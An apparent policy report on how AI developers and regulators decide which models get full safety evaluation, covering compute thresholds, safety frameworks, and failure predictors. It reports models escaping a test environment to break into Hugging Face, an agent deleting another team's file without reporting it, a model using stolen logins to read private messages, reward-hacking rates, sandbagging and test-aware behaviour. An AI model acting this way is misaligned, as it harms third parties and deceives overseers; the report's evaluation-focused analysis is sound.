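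Anthropic can wait until its next Risk Report to cover a new model that isn't significantly more capable. A report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, and the next may follow six months later, so the wait could be about seven months. Anthropic publishes system cards separately, so the model may still have been tested thoroughly when it was released.

Anthropic also expects to analyse similar models together, if it can justify the grouping. This saves work, but whether two models are similar enough depends on what is being analysed. One set of ability tests could cover both Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, because they share the same weights, but an analysis of how easily criminals could misuse Fable wouldn't be enough for Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

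### How the frameworks compare with SpACE

The table compares the frameworks with SpACE. The last column shows who decides whether to inspect a spreadsheet in SpACE, and who approves the result or the release in the other frameworks.

| Method | First check | What leads to the full evaluation | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpACE | Money at stake | Likely and costly errors that justify the hours | The officer |
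| NVIDIA | Use, capability and autonomy | A score of 4 or 5 | Business leader or independent committee |
| Microsoft | General benchmarks | "Frontier capabilities" | Executive officers or their delegates |
| Google DeepMind | For later versions, size, origin and benchmarks | A new frontier model, or a material improvement | A governance body |
| OpenAI | Automated danger tests | Periodic deep dives, or a request from the safety group | Company leadership |
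| Anthropic | None for public models | The calendar, or a significantly more capable model | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| METR's template | General and danger-related benchmarks | Any mark reached, then fourfold effective compute or six months | Internal committee and outside organisation |

Most developers specify more clearly who approves a release than who decides whether a model needs the full evaluation. Microsoft's executives receive a recommendation after the deeper assessment, but its framework doesn't name anyone who must decide whether a benchmark result counts as "frontier". That earlier decision matters more in triage, because a model that doesn't get the deeper assessment may never reach the executives.

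SpACE began with the money at stake, whereas most of these frameworks begin with what the model can do, which is only part of its impact. Butler also counted repeated use, by adding up the tax that passed through a spreadsheet over a year. The equivalent for an AI model is how many people use it, how often, and for what. NVIDIA considers the kind of use but not the number of users. Google DeepMind considers the scale of a release mainly when deciding whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable. It can also skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers.

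Suppose a modest chatbot has 100 million users who each have ten conversations a month. If one conversation in a million leads to serious harm, the chatbot causes 1,000 cases a month. A far more capable research model has 1,000 users who also have ten conversations each. Even if one in a thousand of those conversations leads to serious harm, the research model causes only ten cases a month. A developer that screens on capability would evaluate the research model first. Assuming that both evaluations cost the same and are equally likely to prevent harm, that is the right choice only if the research model's cases are, on average, more than 100 times as harmful as the chatbot's.

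For the disasters these frameworks cover, the ratio could easily exceed 100. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A single user with a sufficiently capable model might cause that, so a model with few users could still be dangerous. Microsoft manages less extreme harms through a separate programme that applies to all its models. Screening on capability is therefore a reasonable way to find models that could cause a catastrophe, but it is a poor way to find a chatbot that gives millions of people bad medical advice.

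Timing is another reason to start with capability. A tax officer examines spreadsheets that a business already uses, and the tax returns show the sums involved. But developers want to test a model before release, when they can only guess how many people will use it. They know much more after release, and Microsoft could easily add the number of users to its six-monthly check, which covers only benchmarks.

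### Who sets the triggers

The main criticism of these frameworks is that developers write their own triggers, interpret them and decide whether they have followed them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 frameworks on every criterion would score 54%, so known methods could make up much of the shortfall.

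All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Stelling and colleagues also criticised phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which make it hard to predict what a company will do or to check afterwards whether it kept its commitments. The triggers for full evaluation are also vague. Two careful people could disagree about whether a model is "significantly more capable" than the last one, and a company in a hurry to release it has a reason to decide that it isn't and avoid a full evaluation.

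Few companies had anyone independent to challenge such a decision. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was 0%, though Anthropic scored 75%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Governance was also the area where companies could gain most by copying each other. A company that combined the best practices of all 12 would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%.

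These percentages rate companies' written commitments, and a company may test more or less than it promises. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a commitment existed rather than how good it was, and they acknowledged that the scoring required subjective judgement. They also thought that low scores might be natural in such a young field. The study predates the 2026 versions of the Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic frameworks, so its scores may not apply to them.

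Outsiders find it hard to learn how much testing developers actually do. In 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. Johannes Heidecke, then in charge of preparedness there, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI said the team remained, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. Readers have little basis for deciding whom to believe without a public record of which tests each model received.

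Developers argue that they need discretion because the science is immature. Microsoft prefers thresholds described in words to fixed numbers because descriptions can suit different models and contexts while understanding of the risks is still developing. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a danger threshold. METR's reference scores support the argument for discretion, since almost every model would now reach cutoffs that seemed cautious in early 2024. A fixed cutoff can also tempt a developer to keep a model's score just below it.

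Anthropic also cites competition. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing its own risks to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. It now worries that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, so it has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance, judged in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that being honest about such limits was better on balance than keeping promises the company wouldn't follow. GovAI welcomed the Risk Reports for making Anthropic more transparent, but noted that they still rely largely on Anthropic's own reporting. It also noted that other companies might use the policy change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

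The law may also encourage vague wording. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks. A precise promise therefore carries more legal risk than a vague one.

The need for flexible thresholds doesn't justify keeping individual decisions secret. A developer could publish a list of the models it screened, with each one's results and the reason it did or didn't get a full evaluation. It could also fully evaluate a small random sample of the models it passed over and publish the results. Microsoft's six-monthly benchmarks can't replace these checks, because a test that missed a danger the first time may well miss it again.

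## How regulators assign AI models to tiers

Developers can leave their own triggers vague, but a law has to make clear which models it covers. Legislators and regulators usually do this by sorting models into tiers, based either on a property of the model, such as the computing used to train it, or on what people use it for. The European Union's AI Act does both. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide that its research service keeps up to date, explains that the law regulates general-purpose models according to their capabilities, and AI systems, the products that companies build with models, according to the risks they pose.

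### The European Union's compute threshold

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its provider must document the model, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Commission presumes that the model has "systemic risk", which puts it in a higher tier. The provider must also evaluate the model, attack it to find weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

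A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. Training on another two trillion tokens would put the model above the threshold but would be unlikely to make it much more dangerous.

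Crossing the threshold therefore creates only a presumption, which the provider can contest. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model crosses the threshold, or after it learns that the model will. With the notification, the provider can argue that its model is an exception, for example because the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The extra duties apply from the moment the model crosses the threshold, and they end if the Commission accepts the argument.

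A model below the threshold can also enter the higher tier. Under the law's European Commission's *Article 51* page, this happens if tests show that the model has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, a law firm's copy of the relevant annex, lists what the Commission must consider:

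- the number of parameters, the training data and the training compute
- the kinds of input and output, including biological sequences
- benchmark results, autonomy and access to tools
- the number of business users and other registered users

The Commission presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU can use it. Of the rules for models, this is the closest to SpACE's question about how much money passes through a spreadsheet. It could catch a chatbot with 100 million users but modest capabilities, which a capability test would miss. But reach is one of several factors the Commission considers, and it doesn't automatically move a model to a higher tier.

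The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, mainly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. The amendments postponed the rules for those systems but left the compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

### Lighter checks within the higher tier

A company can show that it complies with the Act by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which sets out two depths of assessment for models with systemic risk. The company runs light evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points throughout a model's life. It can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, who has access, what tools the model can use, or how much computing the model uses to produce an answer. Worrying results lead to a deeper assessment. The company must also carry out a full assessment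 before it puts the model on the market, though it can reuse parts of earlier assessments that still apply.

Companies choose their own trigger points, as they do in voluntary safety frameworks, but they must justify the choice in writing and give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Someone outside the company can therefore at least challenge a trigger that is too loose.

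The code also sets lighter requirements for a model that resembles one the company has already shown to be safe. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice* gives the example of a company that trains three models at once, such as Anthropic's large Opus, medium Sonnet and small Haiku. If the company shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it does most of the work on Opus. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that whether models count as similar depends partly on whether their benchmark results are comparable.

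The rule also affects who tests the model. The Future of Life Institute summarises the code as requiring qualified independent evaluators unless the company has already proved that the model is comparably safe, or can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. A company that wrongly concludes its model is similar could therefore skip the outside evaluators most likely to notice the mistake. Benchmarks of general ability are weak evidence of comparable safety, because two models with equal scores can differ in how readily they help a criminal or deceive a user. Each new model also needs to be compared with one that had the full assessment, as in METR's template, because small differences could add up over a series of comparisons.

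When outsiders test a model, the code requires "appropriate" access without defining it in detail. Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access, based on how much the model has changed since the last version. For a minor update, evaluators might only send the model questions and read its answers. After a significant jump in capability, they might see some of its internal workings and much more of the developer's information. For a step-change, they might get full access and be able to fine-tune the model. This would save expert time, the scarcest resource, for the models that existing tests are least likely to describe.

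### Which models the EU examines itself

The tier determines what a company must do, but not which models the AI Office itself should test. Since August 2, 2026, the office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, request access to them and seek fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The unit responsible for evaluation had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

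Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests to providers on August 24. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary on unreleased models, reported that more than 30 companies received requests and that these concerned systemic risk. The office's evaluation unit has about one staff member for each of those companies, and some companies have several models. A request for information takes the office far less work than an evaluation, so it could use the answers to decide which models to evaluate in full.

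The law may also apply too late to address some dangers. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal test had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Huxiu notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before release, so whether the duties covered such a test is open to interpretation. The Commission does count internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service or affects people's rights. The code also calls for companies to assess models during development. But a company could still argue that the law doesn't cover a dangerous model it hasn't yet offered to anyone, however much compute the company used.

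### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold for frontier models at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP is therefore presumed to pose systemic risk under EU law but falls below California's threshold. California counts the compute used in later fine-tuning and other major changes towards the total, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages.

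The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. The law doesn't specify which tests they must run. A company's tier under this law mostly determines what it must disclose, whereas the EU's higher tier requires an evaluation. The revenue threshold spares small companies the cost of these duties, although their models could be as dangerous as those of large companies.

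New York's RAISE Act also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, if the computing cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after lawmakers agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

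According to Huxiu, Illinois's law on AI safety measures includes development itself as a trigger, but the main disclosure duties in the state laws still begin when a company deploys a model.

### What training compute misses

Regulators use training compute, a measure of effort, as a stand-in for ability when they assign models to tiers. Compute and ability tend to rise together when developers use similar methods, but a capable model can stay below a threshold in several ways.

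Distillation can give a model skills that its counted compute doesn't reflect. Suppose a teacher model with 500 billion parameters writes two trillion tokens of training text for a student with 10 billion. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so writing the text takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Training the student on it takes another 1.2 × 10^23. The official explanation that accompanies the Act counts the generation of training data, but the total is still only about a fifth of the EU threshold. The explanation doesn't mention the teacher's own training, which gave the teacher the skills it passed on and might have taken 10^26 FLOP.

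A threshold on training compute also doesn't count the compute a model uses while answering. For a model with 100 billion parameters, using 50 million tokens on one task takes about 10^19 FLOP, or a millionth of the training compute in the earlier example. Yet when AISI raised the token budget to that size, the best models completed tasks seven times as long. The code of practice partly covers this gap by naming compute at the time of use as a possible trigger for a light evaluation.

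Most fine-tuning by customers also falls outside these rules. In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The European Commission set this threshold high so that most companies could adapt models without much regulation. Even a company that exceeds it has to document only its own changes. Like Microsoft's one-third rule, the threshold can miss fine-tuning that uses little compute but makes a model more dangerous, for example by training it not to refuse harmful requests.

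A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, matching a model trained today with 10^25 FLOP would take only about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in four years. METR's template accounts for this by counting effective compute, but the EU counts raw operations and relies on the Commission to update the threshold. Cheaper chips also push more ordinary models above the threshold. It can therefore miss capable models that were trained efficiently while catching less capable ones that used more compute.

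A specialised model, such as one that designs viruses, may need little compute and may be unable to do anything else. The EU's rules apply only to models with significant generality, so such a model could fall outside both tiers, even though biological sequences are among the criteria for moving a model to the higher tier.

Legislators knew that compute was a rough measure. The official explanation calls it "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and says that benchmarks should supplement it. It also acknowledges that a model's full abilities may become clearer only after its release. Compute is practical to use before then because a developer has to plan and pay for it in advance. The developer can tell before training ends that the model will cross the threshold, and the regulator can check the claim against records of chips and running time. Benchmark scores come later,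 depend on how hard the testers try, and can understate a model's abilities if it sandbags.

That makes compute a reasonable first filter, since a first filter needs a measure that is easy to obtain and hard to dispute. Compute is much worse for ranking models. Two models at 2 × 10^25 FLOP get the same treatment even if one has a thousand users and the other has a hundred million, and no version of the threshold measures how likely either model is to fail.

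### How government testers choose models

The US federal government has moved from measuring training compute towards testing models' abilities directly. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) now relies on agreements with companies. According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in 2026 to provide models with few or no guardrails, as Anthropic and OpenAI had done in 2024. A task force of several agencies, led by CAISI, tests the models for dangers involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

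The government didn't disclose the terms, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies offer every new model or only their flagships. CAISI can also evaluate models that are already public without waiting for developers to volunteer them. It did this with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it compared with other models on nine public benchmarks and an internal one. Little-known models from smaller companies that haven't signed an agreement seem the most likely to go unevaluated.

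An executive order of June 2026 added a more formal test for hacking ability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes how it works. Officials build a classified benchmark, and a model that reaches the classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to the model before they release it to selected partners. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

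This design measures the danger directly, which compute can't do, and a secret test is harder to train for. But somebody has to run the benchmark before the government knows whether the model is covered, which costs more than reading a number from a training log. The benchmark would also miss a model that was mediocre at hacking but dangerous in biology. The federation's main objection is that nobody outside can catch mistakes when one official both writes and applies the standard. The federation recommends third-party assessment by federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers for money.

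The order's secrecy extends beyond the test questions. Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026) reported that an official gave no immediate details of the metrics or of how the government would report results. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had not published the framework it finalised in August. Without the threshold or a list of the models tested, outsiders cannot estimate how many dangerous models the gate lets through.

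The UK's AISI also has discretion over which models it selects. In 2024, it said it would choose them by the estimated risk that they had harmful capabilities, and would consider how accessible they were. This comes closer to combining likelihood with impact than a compute threshold does, since a dangerous capability matters more in a model that anyone can download. But AISI gave no weights for these factors and no cut-off, and it depends on developers for access to models before release.

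These methods all assess what a model can do, but the harm also depends on who uses it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an attacker's resources to the rungs of a ladder. AI can supply some missing rungs, such as knowledge or computer code, but not a laboratory or enriched uranium. In one study it cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI had no significant effect on whether they completed a multi-stage task. An expert with a well-equipped laboratory might get much more from the same model, so a single rating would be wrong for at least one of these users.

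### Canada's questionnaire for government systems

Canada's federal government assigns systems to tiers by how they are used. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department that wants software to make or support decisions about people must first complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the project, the algorithm, the data, the kind of decision and its effects. The answers are scored, and the total score places the system at one of four impact levels.

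Suppose a department wants software to read applications for a disability benefit and recommend which to refuse. The department gets points because the applicants are particularly vulnerable, because the stakes for them are high, and because the algorithm is hard to explain. It then rates how severe, lasting and reversible the effects on people's rights, health and finances would be. A wrongly refused applicant can appeal, but might go months without income.

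The tool converts the points into a percentage of the maximum. A score of up to 25% is Level I, up to 50% is Level II, up to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV. If the benefits software scores 58%, it is Level III.

Other questions cover safeguards, such as whether the department consulted experts, tested the data for bias and set up a way to appeal. If the department's answers earn at least 80% of the points available for safeguards, the tool cuts the risk score by 15%. Below 80%, there is no reduction. The cut would lower the benefits software's score from 58% to 49.3%, moving it from Level III to Level II.

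The level determines what the department must do. Under the directive as revised in 2023, the department needed at least one form of outside review, such as a report by a qualified expert, at Levels II and III, and at least two at Level IV. A person had to make the final decision at Level III or above, but software could decide alone at Level II. The reduction for safeguards would therefore leave the review requirement for the benefits software unchanged but let the department remove the official who checked each refusal.

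Departments fill in the questionnaire themselves before the review, so a department that overstates its safeguards could lower its own level. Butler saw the same danger in trusting a spreadsheet's documentation without checking it. It would be safer to give credit for a safeguard only after a reviewer had checked it. Adding up points also lets mild answers offset severe ones, as in the Risk Calculator. An irreversible effect on someone's health adds only a few points, so it can't put a system at Level IV by itself.

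But the questionnaire does account for a system's effect on people, which compute thresholds leave out. The benefits software would get the same level whether its model took 10^22 or 10^26 FLOP to train, because applicants would lose the same amount of money. Departments must also publish the results, so an applicant or journalist can see the answers and dispute them.

### How banks rank their models

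Banks had to rank their models by risk long before chatbots existed. They use thousands of statistical models to set prices, detect fraud and estimate how many borrowers will default, and an error can cost a bank as much as a bad loan. In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and another regulator told banks to keep an inventory of their models and to validate riskier models more thoroughly. Validation is an independent check of whether a model works.

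The Bank of England's rules on model risk, which took effect in May 2024, require banks to place each model in a tier according to its materiality and complexity. Materiality covers the money or number of customers involved and how much the model matters to decisions. Complexity covers the data, the method and how easily people can explain the results. A similar guideline from Canada's bank supervisor, which explicitly includes AI, takes effect in May 2027.

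Suppose a bank uses a simple formula to estimate losses on £20 billion of mortgages, and a neural network to choose which customers get an email about savings accounts. If the formula understates losses by 0.1% of the mortgages' value, the bank is £20 million short, whereas if the neural network fails, some customers get an irrelevant email. The bank should validate the formula first, even though the neural network is far more complex. Ranking the models by complexity alone, or by training compute, would put the neural network first.

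Regulators' tiers use materiality as the measure of impact and complexity as the measure of likelihood. Complexity is the weaker measure, as it was for spreadsheets, because a simple model can also use the wrong data. Supervisors let each bank decide how to combine the two, so two banks may put identical models in different tiers. UK regulators expect someone independent to reassess the rankings, which reduces the risk that a bank chooses the ones that suit it.

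The inventory may be the most useful part for anyone who evaluates AI. A bank that lists every model, including those in the lowest tier, can check some of them at random. A regulator can't do this for models below a reporting threshold if it has no list of them.

### Six definitions of a business-critical model

The UK government tried sorting its own financial models, many of them spreadsheets, into two tiers. In 2012, errors in models contributed to the collapse of a competition to run the West Coast Main Line railway, and the Treasury then reviewed how departments checked their models. The review proposed using three criteria, all concerning impact, to decide whether a model was "business-critical": how far it drove essential funding decisions, how essential it was to the department's plans, and whether errors could cause serious financial, legal or reputational damage.

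The National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022) surveyed 17 departments and found 962 business-critical models on their registers. Guidance had left the details to each department, and they had developed at least six definitions of "business-critical".

| Department | Business-critical models |
|---|---|
| Ministry of Defence | 189 |
| Department for Transport | 121 |
| HM Revenue & Customs | 99 |
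| Department of Health & Social Care | 35 |
| Cabinet Office | 6 |
| Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office | 2 |

The Ministry of Defence may have more than 90 times as many critical models as the Foreign Office, or it may use a lower threshold for calling a model critical. The counts don't show which. If one department registered every model that affects more than £10 million of spending, and another only those that affect more than £100 million, a model that affects £50 million would get extra checks only in the first. The total of 962 would then combine counts made with different thresholds. The registers also left out the models of agencies and other arm's-length bodies.

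Even with a precise definition, being on a register wouldn't have guaranteed that a model was checked thoroughly. The National Audit Office's auditors found errors of £800 million and £45 million in two models that nobody had independently verified. In its case studies, the second analyst who reviewed a model often worked in the same team as the first. The office couldn't identify any single body responsible for enforcing standards across government.

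Outsiders could do little to help. Only nine of the 17 departments had published a register since 2013, and only four of those had updated it since January 2017. The auditors sampled 75 critical models and found no public information on 45 of them.

AI developers have the same problem with "frontier" and "significantly more capable", which each company interprets for itself. Compute thresholds have an advantage here because 10^25 FLOP means nearly the same thing at every company, so a regulator can count the models above it and compare companies. Compute is a poor measure of danger, but a register that uses six definitions of "business-critical" can't be relied on to measure anything consistently.

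### Impact, likelihood and the order of the questions

SpACE considered the money at stake first, and the likelihood of error only if the sum was large enough. Of the regulators' methods, sorting models by use comes closest to this order. Canada's questionnaire and the banks' rankings cover both stakes and likelihood, but usually combine them instead of stopping when the stakes are low. Compute thresholds leave out both and sort models by capability, which limits how much harm a model could do in the worst case.

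Two hypothetical systems illustrate the difference. The Canadian benefits software runs on a small model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP and handles 200,000 applications a year. A second department uses a frontier model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP to summarise its internal meeting minutes.

| | Benefits software | Meeting summaries |
|---|---|---|
| EU tier for the model | General-purpose | Systemic risk |
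| California | Below the threshold | Frontier model |
| Canada's directive | Level II or III | Probably not covered, as it decides nothing about people |
| SpACE's first question | Continue | Stop |

If the software wrongly refuses 1% of 200,000 applicants a benefit of $10,000 a year, they lose a total of $20 million a year. An error in the meeting minutes might waste an afternoon. A tax officer would clearly choose to inspect the benefits software, whereas the compute thresholds suggest inspecting the model that writes the minutes.

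But the officer's order works because a VAT spreadsheet has only one use. The frontier model that writes the minutes can also write attack code for someone else, and its developer may not know who that will be. Sorting the model by one department's harmless use would miss that risk. The model's capabilities therefore need one evaluation that every customer can rely on, and each consequential use needs its own. The EU's law has this structure, but its rules for high-risk uses don't fully apply until August 2028.

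None of these tiers includes SpACE's last gate, a check on whether the likely benefit justified the hours. Every model in a legal tier must meet the same minimum requirements, even if evaluating one would take a day and another three months. This helps prevent a company from avoiding evaluations by judging them all too expensive. But when many models fall into a tier, the 36 people in Brussels have to decide which to start with.

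## Which features of an AI model predict failure

The AI Office's evaluators could rank the models within a tier if they knew how likely each one was to fail. But a model can fail in many ways, and some are much better understood than others. Testers have measured how often models cheat on tasks. Other failures are known but too rare to appear in a test, such as a chatbot explaining how to make a poison in one conversation out of ten million. No test covers a third kind, because nobody expected them. A likelihood score needs a different basis for each of these three kinds of failure.

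### Dangerous abilities rise with general capability

A model's general capability is a fairly good guide to whether it could do something dangerous. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on three sets of hacking tests, and Astra did better on all of them. On attacks that a model had to carry out from start to finish, the average success rate was 27% for Sol and 59% for Astra. On tests with real software and hardware, it rose from 14% to 63% for easy challenges and from 17% to 39% for hard ones, though neither model solved any of the most difficult ones.

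Predicting when an ability will become dangerous is harder. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to break in. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, with a twelfth stopped by a technical fault, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, but even that would be a large jump within one generation. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave extra access at the start.

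Small improvements can cause such a jump because a long attack fails if any of its steps fails. An easier AISI network, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps. A model with an 85% chance of completing each step would finish the attack about 0.6% of the time, and one with a 99% chance would finish 72% of the time. Counting completed steps therefore gives an earlier warning than counting completed attacks. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish The Last Ones, did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. A pass/fail gate would have given Opus the same score as a model that couldn't complete the first step.

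### Cheating does not follow capability

Capability is a much worse predictor of whether a model will misbehave during ordinary work. One common kind of misbehaviour is reward hacking, in which an AI agent exploits a loophole to get credit for a task without doing it properly. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of public safety tests launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent asked to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

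| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Choosing models for full evaluation by capability alone could miss the model that cheats most. GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into AISI's hardest network every time, cheated least. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, but general benchmarks would probably rank Flash lower because it belongs to an older generation and to a line that Google sells for its speed and low cost.

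A model's developer is a better but still rough guide to how often it cheats. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, but Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5, and Google's models ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%. Small differences in the table are unreliable because Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario only five times. The true rate for Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, and Astra's 0.8% may come from cheating in a single run.

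A model that rarely cheats may still be unsafe in other ways. When Gray Swan hid malicious instructions in material that agents had to read, Google's newest models were among the hardest to fool. A risk score therefore needs a separate likelihood for each failure mode, as a tax officer would need separate estimates for wrong formulas and wrong data in a spreadsheet.

Misconduct can fall while capability rises. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that a simulation of 54,218 tasks produced 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, Astra took a service's login details and used them to read private messages. The likelihood of serious misbehaviour fell by about half, but the risk would still have risen if Astra's violations were, on average, more than 2.1 times as harmful as Sol's.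 This is possible, since Astra searched for login details more often than Sol did, and Rogero (2026) concluded in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways.

The measured rate also depends on the test. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tied on Gray Swan's scenarios, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that on another benchmark, still in development, Fable cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus in about 30%. Some models may behave better when they suspect they are being tested.

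In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and had every run checked individually. With the ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Earlier audits had found cheating in 0.3% of all logs from a hacking benchmark and in 3.4% of successful runs. The audits used different denominators, but that can't explain a gap this large. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more when told not to. The same model may therefore need different likelihood scores when two companies deploy it with different instructions.

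### Measuring failures in ordinary use

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that models with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in how many failures they produce at the scale of real use. To predict how many failures a model will produce, an evaluator needs its failure rate on queries like those people actually send. An evaluator can use Gray Swan's 25 scenarios to compare how readily models cheat, but not to predict how many of a customer's tasks will go wrong.

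*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI estimates such rates before a release. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next answer. Another model then checked the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalised their predictions before looking at the rates after release.

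Across three releases, the predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When a rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before. This comparison covers only the kinds of misbehaviour that both methods made predictions for.

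Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model worked almost as well as the simulation. The simulation was more accurate for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and its average accuracy was no better. The previous version's record is therefore a surprisingly good predictor for initial screening, and it takes little work to use. But this method always predicts no change, so it can't identify an update that makes a model worse. Among the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at least half, the simulation was more accurate for eight.

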